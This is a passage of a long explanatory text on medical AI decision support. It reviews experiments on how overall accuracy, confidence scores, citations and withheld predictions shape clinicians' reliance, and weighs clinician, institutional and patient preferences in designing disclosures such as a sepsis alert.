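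The 223 physicians in the two experiments of *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) were much less successful. Each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians learned immediately after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so they could have noticed that the labels made no difference.

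Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. The labels looked right because physicians had treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. To discover that the drug worked equally well in both groups, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each.

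In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. About 21 of the 30 patients in each group would recover, so the number of recoveries no longer supported the labels. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when both ratings should have been zero.

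Vinas and colleagues asked the 105 physicians in the first experiment to rate the reliability of the AI's labels after they had seen 60 patients whose results contradicted those labels. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable." The physicians weren't asked at the start, so we can't tell whether their trust had fallen. The ratings also didn't predict how the physicians used the drug. Those who considered the AI unreliable followed its labels about as much as those who trusted it.

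In this artificial task, the physicians had no medical knowledge of the disease and no information about the patients except the labels, while those in the sepsis experiment could compare the advice with what they knew about treating sepsis. Following a label may have been reasonable with no other information, but that doesn't explain why physicians misjudged the drug after seeing the results. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of laypeople that did not present the labels as the work of an AI, so the problem may be labels in general. On a real ward, outcomes take days or weeks to appear and have many causes, so a clinician would find it even harder to detect a meaningless label.

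## Overall accuracy, confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases

If clinicians can't learn from their own patients how reliable a system is, they depend on the figures that come with it. A radiologist might see any of three statements next to the same clot alert, and all three could be true: "This software is right on 80% of scans," "Confidence in this result: 95%," or "Right on 62% of scans from similar patients."

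Overall accuracy is the same figure for every patient, so it can't show which alerts to doubt. Confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases vary from one patient to the next. Experiments suggest that this variation makes them more useful, but also that people follow them when they are misleading.

### How developers compute the figures

Overall accuracy is measured by testing the model, whereas confidence is calculated from the model's own output. A neural network produces a score for each possible answer, and these scores are converted into percentages with the same formula that gives choice probabilities in a discrete choice experiment. If "clot" scores 3 and "no clot" scores 0, the confidence in a clot is e³ / (e³ + e⁰) = 95%. This calculation does not compare the model's earlier answers with the truth.

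Like predicted risks, confidence scores should be calibrated, so that outputs shown with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) notes that many machine-learning models, especially deep ones, are poorly calibrated. Developers can often improve calibration by dividing the model's raw scores, before they are converted to confidence, by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on new cases. Dividing by 2 would lower a confidence of 95% to 82%. But the outputs keep the same order, so a very confident error will still rank above most of the right answers.

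Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are informative or that they are accurate for every group of patients. A model that is right on 80% of cases and shows 80% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores add no information beyond its overall accuracy. A model can be calibrated on average but not for a small group, just as good overall accuracy can hide poor results for that group. For example, it might show 90% confidence for patients with kidney disease but be right for only 60% of them.

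To measure accuracy on similar cases, developers divide the tested patients into groups and calculate the percentage of correct outputs in each. A patient with kidney disease would then get the 60% figure. Deciding which patients count as similar is difficult. Software that grouped patients by pulse and temperature and ignored their medication would place Ibrahim and Hudson's sepsis patient, whose beta-blockers hid a fast pulse, with healthy people. The screen might then show high accuracy on similar patients next to a wrong output.

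### A comparison of all three

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared overall accuracy, confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases. No clinicians took part. The 272 participants, US adults recruited online, used details such as age, education and working hours to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

The AI was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts a person into a group of people from the training data and calculates what share of that group earned more than $80,000. The average of these shares gave the confidence score. The forest was right for 80% of people outside its training data.

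To measure accuracy on similar cases, the researchers trained another decision tree to sort people into groups for which the forest tended to be right or wrong. In the training data, they replaced each person's income with a label stating whether the forest had predicted it correctly, then balanced the data so that half the labels were "correct" and half "incorrect." They thought the tree itself would overwhelm participants, so they showed participants only the forest's accuracy for the group that each person belonged to, such as 82.5%, and its overall accuracy of 80%.

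The new tree could distinguish the forest's right predictions from its wrong ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing on balanced data. Suppose it does equally well on both kinds, and the forest makes 1,000 new predictions, 200 of them wrong. The tree would flag 132 of the errors along with 272 right predictions. The forest would be right on 67% of the flagged predictions and 89% of the rest, but about a third of the errors would go unflagged. The tree was also trained on people whose data had already been used to train the forest, and the forest was right about them 90% of the time. A hospital would do better to train such a tree on cases that were new to its model.

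After ten practice rounds, participants made 40 decisions for a bonus and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40. Its confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both below 80% for four of these errors, which was a useful warning, but both were above 80% for the other four.

| What participants saw | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The prediction only | 79.0% |
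| The prediction and the overall figure of 80% | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| The prediction and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

The researchers' two accounts of these results differ. The 2025 paper says that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions, but *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026), an article for physicians, says that the overall accuracy figure didn't improve them at all.

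The data are closer to the 2026 version. People who saw the AI's overall accuracy scored 0.6 percentage points higher than people who saw only the prediction, which is about a quarter of one decision in 40. Adjusting for age and practice scores removes that difference. A small benefit is still possible, so "at all" is slightly too strong. Participants scored 78% alone and the AI scored 80%, so following the AI more often could hardly have improved their scores in this task.

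The groups that saw confidence or accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than the group with no AI. For a hospital that already has the software, though, the relevant comparison is with people who saw only the prediction. Confidence added 3.5 points over that group, a borderline result that chance might explain, and accuracy on similar cases added 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

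The stronger evidence is about when people followed the AI. The table gives the odds of following it, relative to the odds for people who saw only the prediction.

| | Overall figure | Confidence | Accuracy on similar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| AI wrong, case figures low | 1.4 times (not significant) | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| AI wrong, case figures high | 1.3 times (not significant) | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

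Suppose 70% of people would follow a particular wrong prediction if they saw only the prediction. About 59% would follow it if the screen also showed low confidence, about 87% if it showed high confidence, and about 81% if it showed high accuracy on similar cases. Confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases therefore each helped with half of the AI's errors and did harm with the other half.

This contradicts a claim in the abstract of Wang's article that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. People who saw that figure when the AI was wrong but confident were more likely to make the AI's mistake than people who saw no figure. It did less harm than the confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance. The abstract also presents accuracy on similar cases as what helped, although the group that saw confidence scored a point higher.

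### When an overall figure changes what people do

An overall accuracy figure can matter more if it surprises people. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked 545 laypeople to read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and half the participants learned how many.

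| AI's accuracy | Switched to its guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | About 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time. Telling them that it was less accurate than this made them rely on it less, and kept the worst AI from lowering their own accuracy. There was almost no effect when they were told that it was as accurate as they expected. No version was more accurate than they expected, so the experiment can't show whether learning this would have increased reliance.

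The disclosed figure was the AI's exact record on the five transcripts in front of the participant. No hospital can reproduce that, because a validation figure describes other patients, often at other hospitals. But doctors probably have expectations that need correcting too. In the experiment with meaningless labels for an invented disease, Vinas and colleagues did not tell physicians whether the AI had been validated, and they suspect the physicians assumed it had.

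### Confident errors

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 laypeople 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Seeing the labelled advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when right answers were labelled high confidence or wrong ones low confidence, but by only two points when those labels were reversed.

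The 20 points are best read as an upper limit, because Fregosi and colleagues counted confidence as calibrated only if it was high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong. Real calibration doesn't guarantee this, since one in ten outputs with a calibrated confidence of 90% will still be wrong.

People don't always defer to an AI judgment with a high confidence score. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 laypeople whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Participants saw both the AI's overall accuracy (54% or 89%) and its confidence score for each account. The higher the AI's confidence that someone was lying, the further participants moved from its judgment. Some of this effect comes from the rating scale, which leaves more room to disagree with an extreme rating. But disagreement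 didn't grow in the same way with the AI's confidence that an account was true.

The more accurate AI scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after participants adjusted its judgments, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Loconte and colleagues think participants may have been reluctant to accuse someone of lying. A doctor might similarly hesitate, sometimes rightly, to act on a confident alert that calls for a dangerous treatment.

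Even perfect calibration may not be enough, because people combine the AI's confidence with their own. Trusting an answer more when both are high is sensible only if such answers are right more often. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 703 people who guessed the color of a card after seeing part of the pile. The AI's confidence was perfectly calibrated in three groups. In one of these, the researchers skewed the visible cards so that the players' own impressions fitted badly with the AI's confidence. Players in that group who started with a poor guess corrected it at least 15 percentage points less often than those in the other two.

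### Confidence scores shown to clinicians

Much less is known about clinicians. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain an AI was. In one, seeing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

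In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was right on 81% of images. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the AI's predictions without confidence scores, and later saw the scores. When the AI's confidence was below 90%, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer.

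The abstract also reports that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, but the results don't support this. Trust rose by only 0.1 on a five-point scale, which wasn't significant. The evidence for over-reliance is a 1.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy, which the results table marks as significant, yet it marks an 8.7-point drop with low confidence as far from significant. This suggests a mistake in the table. The images with low confidence were probably also harder, so clinicians might have spent longer on them even without seeing a score.

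The traffic-light signal that helped physicians who received flawed ChatGPT advice is more encouraging. Other models generated the signal, so it didn't depend on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer.

### Systems that decline to answer

Software can withhold a prediction instead of showing low confidence, and doctors sometimes want it to. In interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians complained that AI tends to give an answer even where they would be unsure themselves.

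The experiment in which withheld predictions led clinicians to miss more treatments shows what this can cost. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 259 clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure. The table covers the conditions for which the AI's predictions were likely to do harm:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
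| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. This happened even though clinicians had to confirm, before they could continue, that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition and that they should assess that themselves. They also rated these cases as slightly harder than clinicians without AI did.

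A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold and so caught every wrong one. A hospital doesn't have the true diagnoses in advance and would have to use something like the model's confidence. In the income task, withholding every prediction with less than 80% confidence would have removed only four of the eight errors, leaving the four that people found hardest to reject.

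Language models can also decline to answer, but may not do so when a doctor would. For *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators reviewed 49 altered medical questions and judged that a clinician would hold back on 38, for example to order more tests. The models held back on five of those 38, and on two others where an answer was reasonable. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) argues for distinguishing between holding back because the model needs another fact about the patient and holding back because a clinician should take over. Otherwise, a nurse who sees "no answer" can't tell whether to order a blood test or call a doctor.

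### Hedges, disclaimers and citations in written answers

Language models usually express confidence in words, if at all. A phrase such as "this is uncertain" helps the reader only if the model uses it more often when its answer is wrong. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a model that talked with primary care patients became more confident as each conversation went on, but its confidence was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right. Showing that confidence to the doctors would have given them a false reason to trust some diagnoses over others.

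A standard disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes," is even less informative. It appears under both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help clinicians judge whether a particular answer is right. It might still make people rely on the model less in general, as the low accuracy figures did in the game show experiment. That would help clinicians who rely on the model too much and harm those who reject good advice. None of these clinician studies tested such a disclaimer.

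Physicians may take a citation as a sign that a model's answer is reliable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they could see a model's answers. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one.

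Whether citations help overall therefore depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. Take 100 disagreements in which one of them is right. If the model is right in 80, physicians would end up with the right answer in about 46 cases without citations and 69 with them. If it is right in 50, they would do better without citations, at 63 compared with 56. (This assumes that the citations themselves caused the difference. Some of it could reflect the kinds of questions that had one.)

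### From laypeople to clinicians

The closest comparison of overall accuracy, confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases used laypeople, and nobody seems to have repeated it with clinicians. Clinicians' responses would probably shift in the same direction. Low confidence also made the clinicians in Rezaeian and colleagues' study more cautious, and the physicians who saw citations became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, as did the laypeople who saw high confidence.

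The size of these effects might vary between groups of clinicians, and a reliability figure that influences physicians using a language model might have little effect on dermatologists who trust their own eyes. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong adopted the AI's right answer only 10% of the time, and those who were right kept their answer 86% of the time despite wrong advice. Laypeople sorting art by period in an earlier study changed their minds more readily. Expertise could explain this, but so could the higher stakes or the different task. The physicians in the citation study adopted right answers 64% of the time, so clinicians differ from one another at least as much as they seem to differ from laypeople.

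Feedback is a bigger obstacle to applying this result to clinicians. Behzad and colleagues' participants learned the right answer 50 times, counting the practice rounds, so they could work out how much to trust an accuracy of 70% on similar people. They made better decisions but didn't report understanding the AI any better, which Wang takes as a sign that people learn how far to rely on AI through exposure. If so, clinicians who learn the right answer days later, or never, may benefit much less from seeing the same figure.

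Hospitals also have less data. The tree that sorted the forest's mistakes drew on the records of well over 100,000 people. It had 517 nodes, which makes 259 groups if every question has two answers, so a hospital that had audited 1,000 scans would have about four per group. Broader groups would each contain more scans, but they might hide poor accuracy for patients with kidney disease in a category where the software does well overall. Figures for small groups are also imprecise, so the screen should at least show how many patients each figure is based on.

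## How far clinicians' preferences should decide what is disclosed

A sepsis alert has room for perhaps two lines of text. The clinicians who see it may ask for the reasons behind the alert. An experiment may suggest that a local accuracy figure would lead to better decisions. The hospital's AI committee may prefer to check the software itself and show clinicians neither. A hospital can therefore follow clinicians' preferences, test what improves their decisions, or judge the system on their behalf. These approaches make different assumptions about clinicians:

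| | Follow preferences | Follow the tests | Let institutions judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Clinicians have little and know best how to spend it | Clinicians can spare time for whatever works, even if they dislike it | Clinicians have too little time to assess software |
| Statistical training | Enough to know which information would help | Enough to respond well to the display, even without knowing why it works | The committee needs it and the clinician doesn't |
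| Who answers for errors | The clinician, who should therefore choose | The clinician, using information that someone else chose | The institution, at least for its choice of system |

### Giving clinicians what they ask for

The main argument for following clinicians' preferences is that they don't use information they don't want. Suppose one display would prevent ten errors per 1,000 decisions if every clinician read it, but only 20% do. Another would prevent only four if everyone read it, but 80% do. The first display then prevents two errors per 1,000 decisions, and the more popular one prevents about three. ONC made a similar argument when it abandoned its source attributes.

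But the second display does better because clinicians read it, and they can have reasons to read a display other than liking it. If the hospital moved the first display from a linked page into the alert, and half the clinicians then read it, that display would prevent five errors. Hospitals can also check usage logs to see what clinicians open, which is better evidence than a survey.

Clinicians' responsibility for patients is another reason to give their preferences weight. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, and describe doctors as being, and feeling, ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to patients. People who will have to defend a decision have a fair claim to help decide what they are told when they make it.

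It is harder to say what clinicians as a group want. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyzed the Dutch interviews described earlier. The clinicians mostly wanted guidance on how to act on an output, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance metrics. What the clinicians needed also varied with their role and setting. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in interviews with doctors and nurses. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when software assigns a bed than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that could be confused with another lung disease. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

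The same interviews show why clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to what an explanation should contain. Seven interviewees wanted explanations that fit their own way of thinking, and a senior doctor preferred one method because it "fits with my ground truth." Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is acceptable for explanations to differ from one another if they are consistent with clinicians' reasoning. Such explanations may help clinicians accept the software, but they won't help a doctor who has mistaken sepsis for dehydration and needs to see the raised lactate that doesn't fit that diagnosis. Four interviewees did see value in a plausible explanation that could challenge their view.

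Clinicians can also like a display that makes their decisions worse. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, doctors and students judging chest X-rays liked written rationales best, but when the advice was wrong, they did worse with rationales than with heat maps. Opinion surveys may also fail to distinguish good displays from bad ones. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, for example, clinicians valued all three types of explanation they saw.

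Few clinicians have had training that might help them choose what should be disclosed. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians, in which 89% had used AI for work in the past year but only 20% had any formal training in it. Clinicians are still the best source on how much time they have, when they look at the screen and what they can do in response. They know much less about which information makes them more accurate, because they rarely see the same case with and without it.

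### Giving clinicians what improves their decisions

The second approach is to test information the way drugs are tested. If a trial shows that a display leads to better decisions, the hospital should use it, whether or not clinicians like it or understand why it works.

Few such trials exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) calls for prospective studies that compare predictions presented alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and a measure of uncertainty. The researchers would also record overrides, automation bias and failures in particular groups of patients. Most experiments so far have used invented or past cases, and several of the most informative used laypeople.

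Even a good trial doesn't settle what counts as an improvement, because someone still has to weigh missed cases of sepsis against unnecessary antibiotics.

This approach can also mean withholding something clinicians want. If a test showed that written rationales made wrong advice harder to resist, the hospital would have a reason to remove them. Its clinicians would then have to answer for their decisions without the rationales they had asked for, which is harder to justify than making them read an unwanted warning. One compromise is to show the rationale only after clinicians have recorded their decision. They could still use it to talk to the patient or prepare for an inquiry, but it would be less likely to influence the decision.

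### Leaving the judgment to hospitals and regulators

Doctors rely on laboratory results without checking each analyzer's performance, because the laboratory does that. Hospitals and regulators could likewise check the performance of AI. The law professor Nicholson Price supports part of this argument in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* (2026). Price warns health systems not to assume that clinicians will have the training, time or skill to oversee AI at each patient visit, or even always be available.

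The approach works only if institutions do the checking. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorized by the FDA, which found randomized trials for only 22 of them. Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without FDA review, and Hekler and Buettner list alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many, among its problems. A clinician who assumed someone had checked that the model would work well in their hospital could have been wrong.

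A hospital that checks an AI model on clinicians' behalf would also have to take responsibility for the model's errors. Otherwise, clinicians would still be liable for those errors after losing the chance to judge the model themselves. Mingels and Penders found that trust and accountability already rest largely with institutions, but that clinicians get limited legal and organizational support when an output is uncertain or wrong.

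Institutions can't remove the need for disclosure either. The committee needs the test results. Even if it switches off some outputs and turns other limitations into short instructions, clinicians still need to know about exceptions that depend on the individual patient.

A sensible approach would be for the committee to decide which outputs clinicians see, and for test results, where they exist, to determine what accompanies those outputs. Clinicians' preferences would determine the timing, placement and length, and the choice between displays that work about equally well. In the many cases where there is no test, hospitals will have to give preferences more weight, but they should be wary of anything clinicians like mainly because it is convincing.

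### What patients and the public prefer

Patients' preferences matter as well as those of the clinicians who answer for errors, because patients suffer the harm. Clinicians may not know what patients prefer. In a second West Health-Gallup survey, of 5,330 US adults, 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them. According to Thompson, only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with this. The article calls the difference a gap of 20 percentage points, but the first figure is a share of adults and the second a share of doctors. It is more accurate to say that most of the public was comfortable and most doctors didn't expect it.

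The clearest evidence that the public puts accuracy first comes from two citizens' juries in England. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 36 members of the public spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three systems:

| | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplant matching | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
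| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the health care cases, the jurors thought an accurate answer would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. They noted that doctors don't normally explain to patients how they diagnosed a stroke. In the recruitment and criminal justice cases, they wanted people to be able to learn from a decision or challenge a biased one. The witnesses may have contributed to this difference. The health care witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters.

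In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite in a choice experiment with 1,027 Danish adults. A physician's responsibility for the final decision had a relative importance of 46.8%, compared with 27.3% for explanation, 14.8% for testing for discrimination and only 6.6% for performance.

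The published weights can be roughly compared with the juries' votes. A system that performs significantly better than a physician but gives no explanation scores −0.57, while one that performs as well as a physician and is partly explainable scores −0.59. The standard choice formula predicts an almost even split between them, but the jurors favored the more accurate system by 31 to 5 and 33 to 2. If the second system were as explainable as a physician, its score would rise to 0.79, and about 80% of people would be expected to choose it.

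Part of the disagreement comes from the options people were given. Ploug and colleagues left out systems that perform worse than physicians because they thought hospitals wouldn't use them, and they acknowledge that including them would probably have given performance more weight. That doesn't explain why people differed over systems that perform at least as well as experts. But the jurors had five days to think about what accuracy would mean for patients with a stroke or a failing kidney, while the Danish respondents read phrases such as "somewhat better" in an online survey. The respondents also read in the survey's introduction that AI can be difficult to explain and can treat patients unjustly.

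The range of performance matters just as much in the largest of these experiments. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between visits in which AI would diagnose a rash. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that someone would choose a visit:

| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
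| --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| Representative training data, instead of no information | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US hospital group | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

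Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. But compared with AI that is as good as a general practitioner, better performance adds only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present. On that comparison, the American and Danish results are much closer, since a doctor's involvement matters most in both. The experiment didn't offer explanations, so it can't show how much Americans value them.

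The study did test disclosure of a limitation. People who were told that the training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy patients were no less likely to choose a visit than people who were told nothing about the data. Perhaps those told nothing assumed the data were skewed anyway, or perhaps those told about the bias didn't see why it mattered for a rash. The result gives little support to developers' fear that admitting to skewed data will put patients off.

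In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Xuan Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 340 US patients to choose between labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. (This is not the Zhu who led the AICare study.) A statement of regulatory approval raised the chance that patients would trust the app by 19.3 percentage points, high performance by 16.6, healthcare provider oversight by 15.5, and a statement of what the app added to usual care by 14.1. External rather than internal validation added only 2.8 points, and the plan for managing safety problems made no measurable difference.

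These results show what makes patients trust a device, which may not be what helps them judge it. A manufacturer who used the results to shorten a label would keep the regulatory approval and drop the external validation, although external validation is better evidence of whether the app will work elsewhere. Information about performance also had about twice as much effect on people with high reading health literacy (22.0 points) as on those with low literacy (11.1). Most participants called the labels easy to understand, but 78% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and people can misunderstand a label they find easy.

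Patients sometimes rank explanation above accuracy. Hekler and Buettner cite a survey in which dermatology patients gave explainability a relative importance of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%. In another survey they cite, 76.6% of people were uncomfortable with unexplained AI that was 90% accurate, and 57.8% were still uncomfortable when it was more than 98% accurate.

Patients may also want a different kind of explanation than their doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study of physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with explanations of what would have changed the output. This is a good reason to write separate explanations for each group, but it isn't evidence that either group would make better decisions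 with the kind it prefers.

Many patients also want to know when AI is involved in their care. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 63% of US adults wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care. *Patients want a say over AI in their care* (Becker's) reports that 81% considered it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI makes diagnoses, and 56% said the same about scheduling. Hospitals can meet this demand by telling patients when AI is used, without adding anything to the clinician's screen.

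The most consistent finding is that people want a doctor who can overrule the software. This protects them only if the doctor can tell when to overrule it. Ankolekar (2026) warns that a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may explain its conclusion to the patient without having made an independent assessment. Patients rarely ask what is on the clinician's screen, but their main preference is a reason to show whatever helps clinicians reject wrong outputs, even if clinicians would rather see something else.

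### Comparing designs for the screen

Six designs come up repeatedly in proposals for disclosure:

| Design | Preference it serves | Cost | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits shown before the prediction | Pathologists wanted to know a tool's limits before using it | A few seconds on every case, including cases the limits don't affect | Does reading the limits first make clinicians readier to reject a wrong output? |
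| Warning only for patients it applies to | Clinicians want to know whether a system suits this patient, but already see many pop-ups | Few interruptions at first, more as the list of warnings grows | Do clinicians take the absence of a warning as reassurance? |
| Local performance figures | Clinicians ask how past results apply to their own patients | Little reading, but a lot of auditing | Do the figures help clinicians who learn the right answer late or never? |
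| Short label with detail behind it | Dutch clinicians and AI experts liked a one-page summary best | Little time, but few readers reach the detail | Which facts must be on the first screen? |
| Explanations on request | The need for reasons varies with the case and with experience | Time only for those who ask | Do the clinicians who most need an explanation ask for one? |
| Required review before acting | Patients want a doctor in charge, and radiologists prefer to finish their own review first | Extra time on every case, and delay in emergencies | Does the review stay thorough after months of use? |

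The evidence for showing limits first is indirect. Physicians in the myeloma experiment saw the warning only after choosing a treatment. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, advice had more influence when it came before the physician's own answer, so a limitation might also have more influence if shown first. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes two small experiments that made clinicians compare evidence instead of accepting a prediction. In one, ten participants saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and in the other, 16 saw similar cases instead of marks on the image. Accuracy improved in both, though neither tested a warning. If reading the limits takes five seconds per scan, it would add about eight minutes to a radiologist's work on 100 scans.

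Warnings that appear only for the affected patients have slightly more direct support, because physicians in the myeloma experiment changed treatment more often after a warning than after reassurance. But if a hospital uses ten such warnings, each applying to 5% of patients and overlapping only by chance, about 40% of alerts will carry at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Clinicians would probably start to ignore warnings that appeared this often, so the hospital should keep only those that would change what the clinician does.

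The evidence for local figures is mixed and comes mainly from the income-prediction experiment with laypeople. The hospital bears most of the cost of producing these figures. Bracic and colleagues point out that local checks may matter most to individual patients but are also the most affected by differences in resources. A small hospital may be able to measure how often its alerts are right overall, but not within each group.

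A short label saves time, but readers of the Model Facts label still missed facts about the training data, and even fewer of them would see anything behind a link. Detail for the hospital committee can go behind a link because the committee has time to open it, but a limitation that should change a treatment should not.

Explanations on request tend to be shown for the wrong cases, although they seem to satisfy everyone. The clinician in the first worked example accepted 76 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, and overrode 10 wrong outputs and 4 right ones. If this clinician asked for an explanation only after disagreeing, they would see 14 explanations. Good explanations could lead the clinician to accept the 4 right outputs, but persuasive ones could also lead them to accept the 10 wrong ones. None would help with the 10 wrong outputs the clinician had already accepted, because the clinician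 had no reason to ask about them.

A required review could reach those cases, but only if it makes clinicians think. In the experiment on withheld predictions, a box to tick didn't prevent missed treatments. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that asking clinicians to record their own assessment before they see the output is more promising, though it takes more effort. If each assessment takes two minutes, 20 outputs would add 40 minutes to a shift. That might be acceptable for a cancer diagnosis, but for suspected sepsis the delay could do more harm than the errors the assessment prevents.

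### Wording a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital finds that its sepsis software works differently in patients taking beta-blockers, which slow the pulse. The figures below are invented:

| Per 1,000 patients | Not taking beta-blockers | Taking beta-blockers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with sepsis | 60 | 60 |
| Correct alerts | 45 | 30 |
| False alerts | 94 | 56 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 32% | 35% |
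| Septic patients without an alert | 15 | 30 |
| Chance of sepsis without an alert | 1.7% | 3.3% |

A generic caveat under every alert might read, "This tool may be less accurate in patients taking beta-blockers. Use clinical judgment." This is true, since the software misses half the septic patients who take beta-blockers and a quarter of those who don't. But a clinician who reads it next to an alert will probably take the alert less seriously, which is a mistake. An alert is at least as likely to be right in a patient taking beta-blockers as in one who isn't, because the slower pulse prevents false alerts as well as correct ones. If clinicians dismissed every alert in patients taking beta-blockers, they would overlook 30 more septic patients per 1,000.

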